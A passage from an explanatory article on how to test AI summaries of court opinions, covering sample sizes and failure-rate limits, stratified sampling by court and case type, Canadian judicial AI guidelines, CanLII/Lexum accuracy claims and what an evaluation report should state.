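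Someone who never opens the opinion has no such protection. If a clerk relies on 50 summaries a month and 2% of them have a failing error, about one a month will mislead the clerk. A low failure rate also doesn't guarantee that a particular summary is right, which is why the last row calls for checking that summary itself. To do that, the lawyer has to read most of the opinion.

Public readers vary a lot. Brenda Alm of CanLII told the Law Foundation of Ontario that CanLII's summaries have to work for both hurried professionals and people new to judgments. Clarity deserves more weight for newcomers, but they are also less likely to notice errors.

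### How many summaries to test

Suppose lawyers read a random sample of 60 summaries and find no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^60, which is 5% when p is 4.9%. The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 5%, with 95% confidence, but not lower ones.

| Summaries tested | Highest plausible failure rate if none fails | If one fails |
|---|---|---|
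| 60 | 4.9% | 7.7% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.16% |

The middle column is roughly 3 divided by the number of summaries. In a collection of 950,000, the size of CanLII's, a 5% failure rate would mean 47,500 bad summaries.

These figures assume that the lawyers notice every error that should make a summary fail. That is doubtful, because the reviewers in Steffes and colleagues' study disagreed with one another. If lawyers catch only half of the failing summaries, the true failure rate could be nearly 10% even when they find no failures in a sample of 60. Failure counts from a model grader need a similar correction for the grader's mistakes.

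Sampling each kind of case separately helps because a random sample of all cases mostly reflects the most common kind. Lexum, which produces CanLII's AI summaries, lists 503,595 summaries of federal decisions and 3,824 of Yukon decisions. A random sample of 60 from all the case law it lists would have about 33 federal decisions and probably none from Yukon.

The same thing happens with long opinions. Suppose one opinion in ten is long, and summaries fail for 20% of the long ones and 1% of the rest. The overall failure rate is 2.9%, which might look acceptable. A sample of 60 would include about six long opinions, and there is a 26% chance that all six summaries would pass. To measure the failure rate for long opinions, a rare type of case or a particular court, an evaluator therefore needs a separate sample of 60 from each group to get the 5% limit. The overall rate is then the average of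 the groups' rates, weighted by each group's share of the collection.

A new model or prompt requires a new test, because the old failure rate was measured on a different summarizer. In the study by Elaraby and colleagues, even a more specific prompt changed how much of the argument the models covered. After a pilot project with AI tools, the Superior Court of Quebec told Mach (2026, *Canadian Lawyer survey*) that a tool's behaviour can also change when its provider updates the platform.

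A retest can reuse the old opinions and the lists of events and reasons that lawyers already made for them. It should also include some new opinions, in case someone adjusted the new prompt until it worked on the old ones.

### What courts allow

Court rules on AI summaries tend to limit what people may do with them rather than set a maximum failure rate. The Canadian Judicial Council, which oversees Canada's federally appointed judges, published the second edition of its AI guidelines on 20 October 2026. According to Vernier (2026), in *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge*, the guidelines sort judges' uses of AI into three categories:

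| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| Permitted | Summaries that someone checks afterwards, chronologies of undisputed facts, organizing documents |
| High-risk | Looking for inconsistencies in the evidence, finding the usual range of sentences or damages, translating draft reasons |
| Prohibited | Deciding questions of law or fact, assessing credibility, putting court documents into tools outside the court's control |

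High-risk uses require independent verification. A chronology of the filings in Harlow's case would fit the permitted category, but probably not if it also included the date Freight learned of the suit and the parties disputed that date.

Judges don't usually have to disclose that they used AI, but courts have to be open about the systems they deploy. Mach (2026), in *Canadian Judicial Council releases AI and digital evidence guidelines*, quotes a passage asking courts to be ready to explain how they evaluated, approved and oversee their AI systems. A court can only do that if it kept records of its tests. Vernier adds that the guidelines cover both assessing tools before deployment and monitoring them afterwards. (Salyzyn (2026), in *Summarize This?*, a column in the Canadian legal magazine Slaw, examines one feature of the new edition.)

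*The Use of Artificial Intelligence by Judicial Officers* (2026), from the Supreme Court of Victoria in Australia, has a similar rule. Judges and staff may use court-approved tools to produce summaries and chronologies of case materials, but not as a substitute for reading or hearing the evidence and submissions.

Canada's chief justice, Richard Wagner, told Bronskill (2026) that AI might summarize documents but should never analyse the facts and the law to reach a judgment. That distinction is hard to keep, because choosing which facts go into a summary requires deciding what matters. A judge whose briefing left out Harlow's amendment would start with the wrong idea of the dispute.

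Some courts have tried the tools themselves. Mach surveyed 51 Canadian courts about generative AI in 2026, and 21 replied:

- The British Columbia Court of Appeal lets its law clerks use CanLII's AI summaries to find their way around a case or see quickly whether it is relevant. They can't cite the summaries.
- At the Quebec Court of Appeal, several judges tested AI legal software for several weeks. The test raised so many concerns that the court barred judges, clerks and other staff from using the software. A spokesperson said that evaluating such tools takes resources the court barely has.
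- At the Superior Court of Quebec, 22 judges used Microsoft AI tools from December 2025 to March 2026. The court documented fewer than ten hallucinations (false or invented output) in 893 sessions.

The last result works out to about one hallucination per hundred sessions. This isn't an error rate for summaries, because the judges mainly used the tools to revise, translate and draft text, and the court could document only the errors that somebody noticed.

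### What publishers and Free Law Project do

Lexum's *CatLII is Back, Summarizing and Analyzing Case Law* describes an early experiment in which each part of a summary, such as the facts or the reasons, linked to the relevant paragraphs of the decision. Lexum chose decisions from four appeal courts because summaries of them already existed for comparison. That is a sensible place to start, but good results on appeals wouldn't show how well the system handles trial decisions.

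Canadian Lawyer's *Lexum pilot project using AI to summarize cases expands* gives an early accuracy figure of 90% and reports that the program did better on cases with up to two or three legal issues. The meaning of that figure depends on what Lexum counted. If 90% is the share of summaries without an error, one in ten has an error. If it is the share of correct statements, and errors are independent, only 12% of summaries with 20 statements would be free of errors. Lexum has since moved to a newer model and new prompts, so the figure is out of date.

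Lexum reports that these changes improved references, structure, legal language and the naming of parties, but its announcement gives no error rate. In the user study it cites, people had more confidence in CanLII's AI than in generic AI models, partly because it links to the official text. That confidence doesn't show that the summaries are accurate, but the links make errors easier to find. Lexum has also asked users to report errors. These reports are useful for corrections but are a poor measure of how common errors are, because readers who don't open the decision are unlikely to notice them.

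Free Law Project's advice covers AI's legal work in general. Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, matches each kind of mistake with something that can catch it:

- For a case that doesn't exist, the organization's free Citation Lookup tool shows whether there is a real case behind a citation. A lookup should expose an invention like "Sherbert v. Velelline".
- For a real case that doesn't support the point, the only remedy is to read the case carefully.
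- For a case that a later court has overturned, the remedy is a citator, a service that tracks what later courts did with a decision. Free Law Project is building a free one.

Comparing a summary with the trial court ruling it describes can't reveal a later reversal like the one in Harlow's case. A publisher should therefore also check a citator for later rulings, and keep checking after publication.

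### What a report of results should state

Readers of a test need enough detail to judge whether its results apply to their own cases. Here is what a report should include, with an invented test as the example:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and date | The exact version, its settings, and the week in November 2026 when it wrote the summaries |
| Prompt | The full text, including any word limit |
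| Cases | 240 civil appeals, 60 chosen at random from each of four courts; opinions of 2,000 to 30,000 words; three more that the model couldn't process |
| Standard of comparison | The opinion for accuracy; a lawyer's list of events and reasons for coverage |
| Graders | Two civil litigators who worked separately and didn't know which model wrote the summaries |
| Agreement | "Yes" and "no" answers, raw agreement and kappa for each question |
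| Errors | Separate counts of wrong dates, dates on the wrong event, missing events, missing reasons, wrong speakers, invented statements and wrong outcomes |
| Failures | Seven of 240 summaries, five of them from one court |

If a model did some of the grading, the report should also give the model's version and its detection and false-alarm rates for each type of error.

The last row is more informative than "97% accurate", which describes the same result. Five failures among 60 summaries is a rate of about 8%, so the summarizer may be good enough for three of the courts but not for the fourth.
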